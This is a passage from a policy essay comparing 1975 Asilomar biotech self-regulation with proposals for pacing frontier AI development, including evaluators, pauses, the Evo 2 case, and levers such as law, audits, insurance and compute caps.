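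People still disagree about whether self-regulation worked even in 1975. Luis Campos, a historian who helped organize the 2025 anniversary meeting, described three competing views of the 1975 meeting: a model of ethical responsibility, a needless disruption of science, and a self-serving attempt by an elite to escape regulation.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that AI executives should not set their own pace. Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, accepts that Amodei is sincere but notes that he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Amodei compares embedded evaluators with bank supervisors. Karpf replies that banks have supervisors because the government requires them, and that banks face heavy fines.

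Without such enforcement, Karpf expects evaluators to become more like Arthur Andersen, the auditor of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal. Pay is part of the problem. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. An evaluator doing similar work for $80,000 would eventually apply for a job there.

So far, METR's November criticism of Anthropic's risk report is evidence against this prediction. But job offers and friendships could take years to weaken an evaluator's independence.

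Amodei and Karpf agree more than they appear to. Amodei's November proposals would require embedded evaluators and let the government block releases and internal training. Karpf's remaining objection is that Amodei wants to require practices Anthropic has already adopted, which would give Anthropic an advantage over its rivals. That is a good reason to have someone else write the rules, but not to reject every rule Anthropic supports.

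Government control has its own problems. According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), officials at the Commerce Department's AI safety center were asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about the center's independence. Government officials can also stop work that should continue, as they did with the tuberculosis projects in 2025.

### Would slowing down at home be enough?

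Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks a slowdown confined to the United States would probably fail. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Dario Amodei expects much more safety progress from an extra year or two, so much of their disagreement is about how hard the safety problem is.

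Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent opposes any pause because he fears China would pull ahead, in which case "nothing else matters", Axios reported. Neither can point to evidence of how China would respond, since American companies have paused only parts of their work, and only for a few weeks.

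Researchers in China joined the 2012 flu moratorium, which is somewhat encouraging for an agreement among AI companies. But nobody at Asilomar detected the Soviet weapons program, so an AI agreement would need inspections, which the biologists did not have.

### What the 2025 anniversary meeting said about AI

Participants in the 2025 Asilomar meeting did not reach a common position on AI. One of their 27 statements, or "entreaties", dealt with AI as a tool for biology. More than 100 researchers endorsed that statement, according to Bloomfield, Black and colleagues in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*.

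Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* describes proposals that include data access levels for AI models. These levels would sort models by risk and are inspired by the biosafety levels that grew out of the 1975 meeting. Another proposal is to improve the screening of biological molecules so that it can catch harmful ones newly designed by AI.

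The participants also discussed a case where such precautions failed. The builders of Evo 2, an AI model that predicts and generates genetic sequences, left known human viruses out of its training data. Within a month of publication, a user had added such data and posted the altered model online. A biologist can keep a dangerous microbe inside a sealed laboratory, but people who publish a model can't control what others do with it.

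The entreaty's abstract, which Bromberg published in *3.1 Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Biotechnology*, acknowledges that researchers have yet to develop or adequately evaluate many of the possible safeguards. It calls for regulations and for incentives to follow them. But as Making Science Public points out, signing an entreaty did not commit anyone to anything, so regulators have no promise to adopt. According to GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025), some civil society groups questioned the meeting's legitimacy from the start and said scientists must not regulate themselves.

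### What could replace grant conditions?

Grant conditions worked because the NIH could set terms before an experiment began, controlled money that researchers needed, and could withhold it without going to court. Several tools might give someone similar power over AI companies, but no government is known to have used any of them to slow a frontier lab's research, so the case for each rests mostly on argument.

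**Law** can bind every company in a country. The US government showed in June that it could force Anthropic to withdraw a model within days, but it has since relied mainly on voluntary promises. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms of the White House accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

On December 3 the Department of Justice (2026) announced how prosecutors will evaluate AI companies' compliance programs. According to Smalley's *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (2026), the department's memo cites the accord's expectation of rigorous internal controls but says that the department will not be a "general regulator". Prosecutors may therefore hold a broken promise against a company after something goes wrong, whereas the NIH could refuse to fund an experiment before it began. Legal risk may also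 lead companies to promise less. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale advises clients to think carefully before making voluntary commitments.

A law requiring companies to wait before using new models in research would act earlier. The AI Futures Project estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout. Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly low. All these forecasts are highly uncertain.

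**Audits** can reveal that a model is unsafe, but someone else needs the power to block it. Lifland supports giving the government that power because the alternative is to trust companies to judge their own work, even though the science of risk assessment is too weak to prevent disputes over the government's decisions.

Insurance would work better for ordinary accidents than for catastrophes. Suppose a company has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster, and its insurance would pay at most $1 billion. The average yearly damage is $1 billion, but the insurer's average yearly payout is only $1 million. The insurer would therefore have reason to charge for and try to prevent only a thousandth of the damage.

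AI companies need money from **customers**, and a government or a large bank could refuse to buy from a company that lacks independent audits. But most customers want better models soon, and the subscribers who sued were complaining about slower progress. Customers also have little influence over models that a company uses only internally.

**Control of computing power** is the closest substitute for a grant. A lab needs enormous computing power before it can train a frontier model, and a regulator could measure how much it uses. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research than block models that reach certain capabilities without adequate safeguards. A cap does not require anyone to decide whether a particular model is safe.

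A cap on computing would have to get tighter over time. If better methods halved the computing needed for the same research every year, the amount of research possible under a fixed cap would double every year. Suppliers are unlikely to impose a cap, because they profit from selling more computing. The US government could require one at home, but a cap would bind Chinese labs only if their own government agreed.
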